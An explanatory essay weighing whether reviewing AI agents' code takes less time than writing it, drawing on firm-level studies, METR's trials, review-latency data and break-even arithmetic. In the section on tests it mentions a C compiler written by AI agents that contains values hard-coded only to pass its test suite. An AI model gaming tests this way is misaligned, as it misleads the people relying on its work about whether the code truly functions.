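A post on the blog apenwarr.ca describes a developer who gives an agent a half-hour fix. Submitting the code without reading it saves the developer 27 minutes, but the reviewer still takes five hours. That delay matters to anyone waiting for the fix, but it doesn't measure how hard the code was to read.

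### Agents at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton's study, which found a review bottleneck, is the most careful attempt to estimate how agents affect firms. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' activity. Chen and Stratton say Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but not for its scientific content.

The researchers compare firms that have adopted agents with firms that haven't yet, before and after each adoption. This works only if both kinds of firm would have developed in parallel without agents. The researchers argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with a firm's growth.

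They revised the paper in November 2026. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarises the new version, which covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. After a firm adopted agents, these figures rose:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 44% |
| Pull requests | 35.7% |
| Completed tasks in the tracking system Jira | 13.7% (borderline significance) |
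| Time from submission to approval | 56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | 59.9% |
| "Active review" | 58.5% |
| Comments per change | 38.6% |

The August version, with data up to March 2026, found no significant rise in completed tasks and ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent. The estimate has changed as the data grew, but firms still complete far fewer extra tasks than would be expected from the extra code.

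Larger pull requests can't explain much of the delay. If lines rose by 44 percent and pull requests by 35.7 percent, the average pull request grew by only about 6 percent. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, also reports that size stayed flat. It adds that reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request.

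Queueing alone could produce a rise in latency about as large as the one Chen and Stratton report. In the example above, a team that went from 5 changes a day to 6.8, an increase of about 36 percent, would see latency rise by about 56 percent without spending more time on any review. A different starting point would give a different percentage, so the match doesn't prove that queueing caused the delay.

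In that simple queue, however, all the extra time comes before the reviewer starts. Chen and Stratton also find a 58.5 percent rise in what Woodruff calls active review. This is probably the clock time between a reviewer's first recorded action and the approval, since GitHub events don't show when somebody is reading. If so, it includes the time the author spends making corrections and the wait for the reviewer to return. More requests for changes would then lengthen active review even if the reviewer looked at the code only briefly each time.

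In the revised paper, Woodruff also estimates effort more directly, reporting that coding labour fell by 22.7 percent and review labour rose by 43.4 percent. Dividing both by the growth in pull requests gives 43 percent less coding labour per pull request, but only about 6 percent more review labour. This arithmetic is rough because it combines separate estimates, and the labour is inferred from logged events rather than timed reading. But if the result is roughly right, an average review takes about as much work as it did before agents, and most of the added delay is waiting.

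In an extreme case from one of the paper's interviews, quoted by Pipeline Mag, a junior engineer worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes. That person could look at the junior's work about once a week. A change submitted at a random time in the week would then wait three or four days on average, even if it took only ten minutes to read.

### What the Harvard study contradicts

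Woodruff withdrew two claims after reading the revision. The day before, he had written that when output triples, review either takes over the whole job or becomes a rubber stamp, with most teams choosing the rubber stamp, and that what teams ship with AI "breaks more". Comments per change had in fact gone up, and bug reports per developer hadn't changed significantly. Although 79.1 percent of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing, and in 82.8 percent of reviews the reviewer already knew the code.

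This is good evidence against widespread rubber-stamping at these firms, but weaker evidence that reviews are thorough. A comment may concern formatting, as many did at Microsoft in 2013, and a count of bug reports leaves out faults nobody has noticed. Woodruff adds that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

Some of the extra delay may also come from new rules. One of the 21 engineers the researchers interviewed said their company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Such a rule lengthens the queue for the few people who can approve the code, even if the code is no harder to review.

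In its own account of an early version of the paper, however, Jellyfish wrote that pull requests were moving faster and cycle times were shrinking. That version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. ZenML's *Large-Scale Analysis of AI Coding Tool Adoption and Productivity Impact* (2025), which summarizes other Jellyfish research on 20 million pull requests, reports a 24 percent fall in cycle time.

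Cycle time usually runs from the start of the work, so it can fall even as review gets slower. Suppose a change takes ten hours to write and ten to get through review. If an agent cuts the writing to four hours and review grows to 11.2, cycle time falls 24 percent, from 20 hours to 15.2. Most of the earlier data also came from tools that suggest code while a programmer types, whereas Chen and Stratton found the review bottleneck only after firms adopted agents.

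Without using Jellyfish's data, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang find a similar bottleneck in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They find that AI's large effect on coding shrinks by the time software reaches users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI work replaces little of the remaining human work. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use didn't. Reviewing could be much less work than writing and still cause such a bottleneck if AI speeds up reviewing less than writing.

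### Larger changes

Change size is a more serious problem in other datasets. At Meta, the number of significant lines in each change that a human submitted and merged rose 105.9 percent in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose 51 percent. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

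If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now submits about 3.1 times as many lines. Reviewers reading at their old pace would need about three times as many hours, so the share of reviews completed promptly could have fallen even if each line is no harder to review than before.

Meta responded with RADAR, a system that reviews low-risk changes automatically. By the time of the paper, it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that, compared with changes reviewed by people, the median "review wall time" was 35 percent lower and the median time to close was "over 330%" lower. The second figure can't be literally correct, because a duration can't fall by more than 100 percent. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, written for the analytics company DX, interprets it as 3.3 times faster, a cut of about 70 percent.

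Neither figure shows that people read code faster. RADAR merges some machine-written changes after a delay during which a person can object but doesn't have to look, so these changes have a review time even if nobody read them. RADAR also chooses low-risk changes, which people would probably have reviewed faster anyway.

Removing easy changes can make human reviewing look harder. Suppose a reviewer has eight changes that take ten minutes each and two that take an hour each, for an average of 20 minutes. If an automated system handles six of the easy ones, the average rises to 35 minutes, even though the reviewer's total review time falls from 200 minutes to 140 and no change has become harder to review.

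Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, reported a widely quoted 91 percent rise in review time and a 154 percent rise in average pull request size at organisations that had adopted AI coding tools heavily. If the two averages cover the same pull requests, review time per line fell by about a quarter. Review time may be mostly waiting, though, so these figures don't establish whether reviewers read faster or more slowly.

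Anadea's *Software Development Bottlenecks* cites other Faros AI data, on 22,000 developers, in which the time to first review rose by 156.6 percent and the share of pull requests with no review rose by 31.3 percent. The second increase makes the first harder to interpret, because if teams have stopped reviewing their simplest changes, the changes they still review are more difficult on average than before.

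### Sixteen hours of waiting

LinearB, another company that sells both engineering analytics and AI code review, measures the time a pull request waits for review separately from the time after that wait. Pearson (2026), who works at LinearB, presents the results in *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*. LinearB's 2026 benchmarks cover 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams in 42 countries.

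| Measure | AI-generated | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|
| Average pickup time | more than 16 hours | about 200 minutes |
| Review once begun | about 194 minutes | about 252 minutes |
| Merged within 30 days | 32.7% | 84.5% |

The first two rows add up to about 19 hours for AI-generated pull requests and 7.5 hours for the others. A reader could conclude from the total that AI-written code takes more than twice as long to review, or from the second row alone that it takes 23 percent less time.

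Pearson thinks the shorter review "likely reflects superficial validation", partly because the changes are larger. The 75th-percentile pull request has over 400 lines when written with AI assistance, about 290 when written entirely by agents, and 157 when written without AI. Reviewers therefore seem to spend much less time per line on AI-generated code.

Reviewers may be skimming AI-assisted code, or the code may need less study. LinearB finds that AI-assisted pull requests consist almost entirely of new code. In unassisted ones, the share that modifies existing code is about 37 percent at the 75th percentile. A reviewer may have fewer connections to trace in a new, self-contained file than in changes to an old one. LinearB doesn't compare similar tasks or count the faults that reviewers missed, so its data can't distinguish between the two explanations. LinearB also has a commercial interest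 in the skimming explanation, because it sells tools to companies whose human reviewers can't keep up.

The merge rates change the comparison again. If every pull request took the average review time, AI-generated code would need 593 minutes of review per merged change, compared with 298 for unassisted code. The true gap is probably smaller, since some unmerged pull requests may never have had a reviewer. Pearson notes that teams also abandon speculative work when their priorities shift.

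### Comparing changes in the same repositories

Projects differ in how strictly they review, so it helps to compare AI-written and human-written changes to the same projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) does this using AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents to popular projects, 61 percent had no recorded review. In the projects that also had human-written pull requests in the data, 29 percent of the 9,616 pull requests by agents had no recorded review, compared with 35 percent of the 5,574 written by people.

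In shared projects, agents' changes were slightly more likely than people's to get a review. A comparison across all projects would make it look as if reviewers ignored agents' changes far more often.

Many of these reviews came from bots. Humans took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the people's. But about 26 percent of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI system, such as to fix something or run a test, compared with 1.6 percent on human-written changes. When a reviewer tells an agent to fix a fault, the platform records a review comment, but part of the work belongs to K, the writing and debugging that an author would otherwise do.

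Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes. They also couldn't see silent reviews, in which a maintainer reads the code and merges it without commenting. They counted "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, just as they counted detailed criticism, so their categories don't measure how closely anyone read the code.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that reviewers exchange 11.8 percent more rounds over AI-generated code than over human-written code. It examines 278,790 conversations, according to Rahman and colleagues, each attached to a particular block of changed lines. The increase is small in absolute terms. If human-written code needed two rounds on average, AI-generated code would need 2.24. A round can be a one-word correction or an hour's argument about a design, so more rounds needn't mean proportionally more work.

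The study also found that related code changes followed conversations more often when people reviewed human-written code than when AI agents were involved. Some of the additional rounds may therefore be repeated requests that the agent failed to carry out.

Separating AI-written pull requests from human-written ones isn't enough to control for change size, because size also varies by agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests by Claude and Devin change significantly more lines than those by people, while Copilot's change significantly fewer. If a company switched from Copilot to Claude, its reviews could take longer only because each pull request changes more lines.

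The datasets differ in how much they reveal about the three things a fair comparison would have to hold constant:

| Source | Change size | Task type | Review depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton | Lines per pull request up only about 6% | No change in the predicted length of tasks (August version) | Comments and bug reports, but not missed faults |
| Adams and colleagues | Not held constant; lines per change doubled | Not held constant; RADAR takes low-risk changes | Later reversals and incidents only |
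| Pearson | Reported but not held constant | Not held constant; AI-assisted changes are mostly new code | Not measured |
| Faros AI | Average up 154% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duma and colleagues | Not held constant | Same repositories, but not the same tasks | Type of comment only |
| *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | Not stated | Not stated | Number of rounds only |

### Skimming and putting off

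Suppose a proper review of a certain kind of change takes an hour, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. One reviewer spends the full hour on each person's change but skims each agent's change in 15 minutes. Judged by that reviewer's recorded times, AI-written code will look four times as easy to review, and the records won't include the faults the reviewer missed.

Another reviewer spends the full hour on both human-written and AI-written changes but puts off the AI-written ones for two days, because no colleague is waiting for them. If we measure effort by latency, AI-written code will appear far harder to review in these records.

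LinearB's averages show a long wait followed by a short review, which is what a company would see if its reviewers put off reviews and then skimmed the code. Pearson suggests that when no colleague needs help, reviewers feel less urgency and don't know whom to ask about the code. Developers don't want to do more reviewing anyway. Houck cites earlier research in which they said they would ideally spend only about 7 percent of their time on it.

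The same averages could also arise without skimming. Reviewers might read an agent's change carefully before writing anything, then post all their comments at once. A platform that starts measuring review time at the first comment would count that reading as pickup time. With a colleague's change, they might comment as they read, so more of the reading would fall within the recorded review.

Bots can distort the figures in the other direction. More than one in five reviews on GitHub now involves an agent, according to figures Osmani cites. If an AI reviewer comments within a minute and the software counts that as the start of the review, pickup time falls to almost zero, and the hours before a person looks at the change count as review time.

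Asking developers about review time avoids some of these problems but introduces others. In the survey *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3 percent of frequent AI users said the tools had not reduced their code review time. A year later, most respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey thought AI had made their reviewing faster. Both groups could be right, because if each review takes 20 percent less time but a developer does 30 percent more of them, total review time rises by 4 percent. Frequent users in the 2025 survey were more likely than other developers to report doing more reviews.

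### What a decisive measurement would record

None of these datasets records how long the reviewer would have needed to write the same change, so they can't supply the comparison at the centre of Grinberg's claim. Better review logs alone wouldn't provide that writing time.

Researchers could recruit developers who already work on a codebase and give them pairs of tasks that other developers had found about equally long and difficult. Each participant would write the code for one randomly chosen task in each pair and review an agent's code for the other. Participants could run the code in both cases, as they would at work. The researchers would record active minutes, including time participants spent reading other files, testing, instructing the agent and reviewing attempts they later rejected. Screen recordings would help to separate work from time when a window was open but unattended.

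Researchers should time both writing and reviewing until the code meets the same standard. They could thoroughly test all the accepted changes, have independent experts examine them, and count the remaining faults. To calculate the reviewers' detection rate, they would also need to know how many faults each agent's version contained before review.

Suppose participants took 90 minutes to write a change and left one fault in it, and took 40 minutes to review an agent's version and left three. To tell whether reviewing is less work, the researchers would have to find out how much longer the reviewers needed to get down to one fault. If they needed 20 more minutes, reviewing would take two-thirds as long as writing. If they needed another hour, reviewing would take longer than writing, and Grinberg would be right about that kind of change.

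His standard also requires being able to modify the code later. To test this, the experiment could have participants return a month after the first session to repair or extend both the changes they wrote and the ones they reviewed. If the reviewed changes took 30 minutes longer to extend, that would cancel the 30 minutes saved in the first session.

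## When delegating and reviewing takes less time than writing

Comparing the time to review code once with the time to write it understates how long delegating to an agent takes. The developer also has to write a prompt and, if the result isn't good enough, prompt and review again.

Let q be the minutes it takes to write a prompt, and p the acceptance rate, the share of attempts that the reviewer accepts. The developer has to understand the specification either way, so S cancels out again. That leaves q + M + C for each attempt, compared with D + K for designing, writing and debugging the change by hand. If the reviewer is equally likely to accept every attempt, however earlier ones turned out, an accepted change takes 1/p attempts on average. Delegating then takes less time when

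(q + M + C) / p < D + K

Suppose D + K is 60 minutes and a prompt takes five:

| Review time per attempt (M + C) | Acceptance rate | Time per accepted change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 40 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 50% | 90 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 75% | 60 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 100% | 45 minutes |

Delegating saves time if the reviewer accepts more than one attempt in three when reviews take 15 minutes, or more than three in four when they take 40. A better agent raises p, but even with one that never fails, the developer still spends q + M + C. If reviewing takes at least as long as writing, as Grinberg says it does for him, delegation can't save time no matter how reliable agents become, unless their code also becomes easier to review.

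Attempts often aren't independent, because an agent that fails at a task once may keep failing at it. Suppose an agent completes half of all tasks on the first attempt and never completes the rest. With 15-minute reviews, a developer who tries once and then writes the failures by hand averages 50 minutes per task. Trying up to three times before writing by hand raises the average to 70 minutes, which is longer than writing every task by hand from the start. In the Hacker News discussion of Grinberg's essay, kasey_junk recommends going back to writing by hand after two or three failures, and treats them as a sign that the specification, the tests or the surrounding code needs work.

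### The futzing fraction

The programmer Glyph Lefkowitz (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, proposed a similar calculation:

FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

W is the time to write a prompt, I is the time the AI system takes to respond, C is the time to check the response, and E is the price of the response converted into working time. P is the probability that the response is good enough that no further prompt is needed, and H is the time a person would take unaided. Delegating wastes time if the fraction is above 1. Lefkowitz's C covers all the checking, so it corresponds to M + C here. He includes I because he assumes the person waits for the response, but a developer who does something else in the meantime can leave out most of I.

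He tries the formula on a case he considers absurdly favourable to AI. The task takes a person 45 minutes, while writing a prompt and checking the response take five minutes each. The response takes one minute to generate and costs as much as one second of work. The fraction is 0.49 if the person needs two attempts on average, 0.98 with four and 1.22 with five.

A person working unaided spends time understanding the specification, so H includes S, but it is easy to forget S when timing prompts. If S is 30 minutes in the example with 40-minute reviews and a 50 percent acceptance rate, H is 90 minutes. Counting S in H but not in the delegation time makes the fraction exactly 1, even though delegating would take 120 minutes and writing 90. Leaving S out of both times avoids this mistake.

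Lefkowitz mainly worries that people will underestimate C, the time spent checking, and overestimate P, the probability that the output is correct. He compares prompting with playing a slot machine. People easily forget ten minutes lost on a useless response, but they remember a prompt that finishes a four-hour task, even if they had already spent six hours on failed prompts.

Published acceptance rates don't settle the matter. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8 percent of 567 pull requests made with the agent Claude Code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites another in which an agent built into an issue tracker fully succeeded in only 8 percent of attempts. At 20 minutes per attempt, each accepted change would take 24 minutes at the first rate and 250 minutes at the second. Both studies examined earlier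 agents, and a merge rate can be much higher than p because developers may discard or repair poor attempts before submitting anything.

### Discarding whatever is unclear

Thomas Ptacek, who posts on Hacker News as tptacek, once had a full-time job reading code for security holes. He says Grinberg's estimate of review time is roughly true for him too, but he argues that developers don't have to read an agent's code that carefully when the task is simple and repetitive.

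Ptacek models his reviewing on the eBPF verifier in Linux. People can load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, while it is running. The verifier first checks that a program won't crash the kernel, for instance by confirming that every loop ends after a small number of rounds. It accepts only patterns it can recognise as safe, so it also rejects many good programs. Ptacek treats agents' code the same way, accepting what is obviously right and discarding anything that makes him hesitate. He might give an agent ten tasks in the morning, keep the three or four results that look worth pursuing, and prompt again for the rest.

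Suppose he accepts 35 percent of attempts, spending 15 minutes on each one he accepts and two on each one he rejects. Each accepted change then takes an average of 33 minutes: 14 of prompting, four of rejecting other attempts and 15 of review. If he read every attempt in full, the average would rise to 57 minutes, almost as long as the 60 needed to write the change.

This comparison slightly overstates the rule's advantage, because a more patient reader would accept some of the code that Ptacek throws away. If that reader accepted half of the attempts, the average would be 40 minutes, and Ptacek's rule would save only seven minutes.

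Other commenters doubt that enough code would pass. One, bluefirebrand, thinks code is never "obviously right" unless it is trivially simple. Another, saulpw, expects to reject 95 percent of submissions under such a rule. At that rate, each accepted change would take 153 minutes by Ptacek's times. sensanaty imagines an agent opening 30 pull requests before one is acceptable, which would take 223 minutes. Delegating breaks even with writing at an acceptance rate of about 15 percent, or roughly one attempt in seven.

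One objection, from smaudet, is that code routine enough to review at a glance could probably have come from a library or template. In reply, vidarh gave the example of a thousand-line program that an agent wrote to communicate with a server. No template could have produced it, because the agent had to read the server's code first. The program passed its tests, and vidarh skimmed it to make sure that its only file operation was reading the files it received. That was enough review for a program that nobody else would use for some time, but a payment system would need a closer look.

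### One expensive repair

Ptacek's rule protects a reviewer from code that looks wrong, but `order_total` would probably pass. A fair comparison has to include the time spent later on faults that pass review.

Suppose that accepting an agent's change after a quick review adds a 2 percent chance of a 40-hour repair, compared with writing the change by hand. The added risk raises the average time per delegated change by 48 minutes, from 33 to 81, which is 21 minutes more than writing it by hand. The two would take the same time on average if the added risk were about 1.1 percent.

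A developer could easily miss this. Over 50 changes, the rule saves 22.5 hours, at 27 minutes per change, while the extra repairs take 40 hours on average. But there is a 36 percent chance that none of the 50 changes will cause such a repair, in which case the developer would conclude that the rule works well.

Reading every attempt in full takes 24 minutes longer per accepted change than following Ptacek's rule. The extra reading saves as much time as it takes, on average, if it lowers the risk of a 40-hour repair by one percentage point. For a program like vidarh's, where a repair might take two hours, a 2 percent risk adds less than three minutes of expected repair time, so careful reading would be hard to justify as a way to save time.

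### Understanding the change before generating it

Edward Yang recommends doing more of the thinking before there is any code to review. In *Read Less, Steer More* (2026), he recalls coaching junior programmers who wanted to get better at reading code because working with agents required so much of it. He told them to treat the agent as a very fast typist and to insist on having things done their way. He points out that nobody complains about having to read code they have just written, and that the more closely someone directs an agent, the more its code feels like their own.

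In the break-even condition, Yang's developer spends D before the agent starts, which lowers M and probably raises p. Suppose design takes 20 of the 60 minutes needed to write a change. The developer designs the change once, then spends ten minutes on each detailed prompt and ten on each review, and accepts 80 percent of attempts. The total averages 45 minutes, half the 90 minutes needed when each review takes 40 minutes and the developer accepts half of the attempts.

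However, the method can save only part of K. If design took 50 of the 60 minutes, the same prompts and reviews would bring the total to 75 minutes, and writing by hand would be quicker. Yang also accepts that people discover some things only by writing, testing and running code, and that this still has to happen at human speed. He thinks someone who works out a design by typing should keep typing, at least at first.

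Daniel Berry, in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software* (2025), gives a different reason to understand the task first. Berry, who teaches requirements engineering at the University of Waterloo, tells his students about a boss who orders the programmers to start coding while the boss finds out what the customer wants. Berry concludes from older studies that correcting a requirements error during programming costs ten times as much as writing that code correctly at the start. If a tenth of the code is wrong, correcting it costs as much as the original programming, so starting early doubles the total cost.

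Berry then applies the same reasoning to AI. Early reports found that about a quarter of ChatGPT's code was wrong, so correcting it should take 2.5 times as much work as writing everything by hand. He expects the actual amount to be higher, because the old figures come from people correcting their own team's code, while nobody knows the generated code or where its faults are.

The factor of ten doesn't apply well here. The studies in Berry's table compare correcting a requirements error during coding with correcting it while the requirements are still under discussion, not with writing the code. Many of an agent's faults are ordinary coding mistakes, which Berry says are easier to fix than requirements errors. A developer can also discard generated code instead of correcting it. Berry advises human teams to start again when their code is faulty, and starting again is much faster when a new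 attempt takes a five-minute prompt.

His warning is more convincing when nobody has settled the specification. If the shop's owner hasn't decided whether cancelling an order restores a use of the discount code, an agent will still produce a complete program, just as the boss's programmers would. Having the agent try again won't help until somebody asks the owner. Prompting may even reveal the question quickly, if the developer notices which answer the agent assumed.

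Berry admits his hypothesis is hard to test. A program small enough for a three-hour experiment wouldn't represent industrial software, and few companies would pay to build a real system twice.

### METR's trials

Randomised trials avoid some of these difficulties by measuring the total time a developer spends on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known of these trials, conducted for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24 percent, and afterwards still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent, which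 supports Lefkowitz's distrust of such estimates.

The trial ran from February to June 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown it found is out of date, but its breakdown of the developers' time is still useful. In screen recordings of 44 tasks done with AI, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4 percent waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, although 75 percent said they read every line of generated code.

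If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and cleaning up would account for about 11 minutes. Without that work, the task would still take about 108 minutes, so visible reviewing can't explain the whole slowdown. But M may be larger than the recordings suggest. The researchers labelled what they saw on the screen, so when a developer ran generated code to find out what it did, they could have labelled that as testing.

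The slowdown seemed to be larger on tasks the developers knew well. For an expert, D + K is short, so an agent has less time to save. The AI tools also lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of their projects, such as which odd-looking lines were needed to handle old data, and this probably lowered p.

An earlier trial found that developers finished 56 percent faster with Copilot. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes the difference to task complexity. Participants in the Copilot trial all built the same basic web server and, as Becker and colleagues point out, could see the automated tests it had to pass. The tests did much of the checking, so participants could succeed without fully understanding the code.

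METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

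METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand (METR, 2026). One avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this selection worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates, and is redesigning the experiment.

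Some task selection had already occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second trial and found a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that developers have some ability to tell which tasks are worth delegating. An average over all tasks can therefore understate how much time AI saves someone who delegates selectively.

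Both trials timed whole tasks, so their percentages are based on totals that include S. If understanding the specification takes 30 minutes of a 90-minute task, an 18 percent reduction saves 16 minutes, or 27 percent of the other 60 minutes. The trials counted only the time of the developer doing the task. A colleague's review takes additional time, and Chen and Stratton found that this kind of review has become a bottleneck.

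### Robots, games and a day's work

In the newest experiment, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026), four engineers at a German company that programs industrial robots did six types of task both by hand and with an agent, on two days eight weeks apart. The agent made them faster only when they had to write movement routines between many positions. Each pair of positions needs one routine in each direction, so ten positions need 90 routines. The break-even condition favours delegating this kind of task, because typing 90 similar routines takes a long time but a reviewer only has to understand the pattern once.

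The engineers also delegated trivial edits, for which writing the prompt can take longer than making the change. Their results with the agent improved by the second day, but practice may not have been the only cause, because the researchers had by then given the agent automatic access to the programming manual. Confidentiality rules limited the engineers to a model that could run on the company's own server, GPT-OSS 120B, which is much weaker than today's best. The study had only four engineers and a time limit on every task, so it can't give a general figure for the time saved or separate reviewing from the rest of the work.

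In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a browser game based on tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code, while the others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but afterwards they did much worse on questions about their own code.

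All the students then had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it scored slightly higher because they started from better games, but they scored lower once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less, which fits Yang's advice, although weaker students may also have been more likely to accept edits that way. The agent used GPT-4.1, an older model, and a newer one might produce a better first version without improving the student's understanding of it. Some of the time saved probably came from skipping M, so the experiment doesn't show that a review that met Grinberg's standard would have been faster than writing.

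*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites an experiment which found that code written with AI was no harder for other developers to modify later. The two results are compatible because other developers have to build a mental model of the code whoever wrote it, while a developer who delegates gives up the model they would have gained by writing it.

Surveys suggest that developers usually save more time on writing than they lose to any added review. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82 percent of respondents said they spent less time writing code, and 69 percent said they spent less time overall. On average, respondents reported spending less time on five of six tasks, the exception being reviewing. But METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge such savings.

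The time saved also depends on whether the developer would have done the task without AI. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. If an agent writes a small tool that nobody would have built by hand, the developer hasn't saved D + K, and even a short review is additional work.

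The research group Epoch AI examined changes that contributors merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of the days people contributed, the code they merged would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours to write without AI, according to AI models' estimates. If those estimates are right and the work didn't begin on earlier days, the contributors must have spent less time prompting and reviewing than writing would have taken. The data don't show how closely they read the code.

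## Checking code without reading all of it

The strongest reply to the comprehension argument is that programmers trust a lot of software they have never read, including the compilers that translate their own programs. If tests, proofs or other programs can establish that a change is right, a reviewer can skip M, the work of reconstructing a mental model, and approve the change after understanding only S, what the code is supposed to do.

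None of these methods removes S. A test needs an expected result and a proof needs a statement to prove, so someone still has to find out whether a customer is allowed to combine two discount codes.

### Tests

A test checks the code on one input, so what a set of tests can establish depends on which inputs somebody chose.

When one agent writes both the code and its tests, as in the earlier `order_total` example, a single misreading can make both wrong. Suppose the shop's owner asks for free delivery on orders over £50, and the agent takes this to include orders of exactly £50. It writes `total >= 50` and a test that expects free delivery at £50, and the test passes. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) warns that tests can't expose a wrong assumption they share with the code. He also describes a C compiler, written by AI agents, that contains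 values hard-coded only to pass its test suite.

Tests that people wrote beforehand avoid the shared misreading but miss other problems. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-generated changes to three open-source projects. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to decide whether an AI system has fixed a real problem. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change, and they accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected those, about half of the AI-generated changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

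Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour can't detect. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that requires a function name that isn't in the task description, so it rejects correct solutions that use a different name.

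The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each agent had a single attempt with no feedback. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. A later benchmark, FrontierCode, is meant to measure whether code is fit to merge. In June, the best model passed 51.8 percent of 150 tasks and 13.4 percent of the 50 hardest, according to AI Beat (2026). Stronger models have come out since.

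### A company that didn't review

Dan Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* makes the best case for testing code instead of reading it. Luu, a software engineer, spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a small processor design company. Its engineers didn't review code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. Instead, about 1,000 machines constantly generated and ran random tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Luu says the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, a much better record than at any software company he has worked for.

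Testing that replaces reading can take more human work than reading does. Luu estimates that Centaur spent 55 percent of its effort on testing and 45 percent on development, or 73 minutes of testing for every hour of development. The routine change in the earlier table needs 30 minutes of review per hour of writing. Centaur's testers presumably found far more faults than such a review would, so the comparison doesn't show that reading is a better use of time.

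Random testing, which programmers also call fuzzing, needs a rule that should hold whatever happens, because nobody can write down the right answer for millions of random inputs. For the discount codes, the owner's request supplies one:

```python
def check_discount_code(shop, code):
    uses_at_start = code.uses_left
    for step in range(1000):
        shop.do_random_customer_action(code)
        assert code.uses_left == uses_at_start - shop.paid_orders(code)
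```

The function imitates a customer who adds items, opens the basket and pays in a random sequence. After each action, it checks that the discount code has lost exactly one use for every paid order. With the faulty `order_total`, the test would fail soon after the customer opened the basket. The tester needs to know what the owner wants and what customers can do, but not which pages call `order_total`. A careful reader of the diff could easily miss this fault, but the test finds it without anyone reconstructing the program's design.

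The check works only if opening the basket is one of the actions the generator can produce. If it isn't, more runs won't help. If a million independent random runs all pass, a tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three runs in a million would fail, but only for inputs generated in the same way. That estimate doesn't cover an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately to find a weakness.

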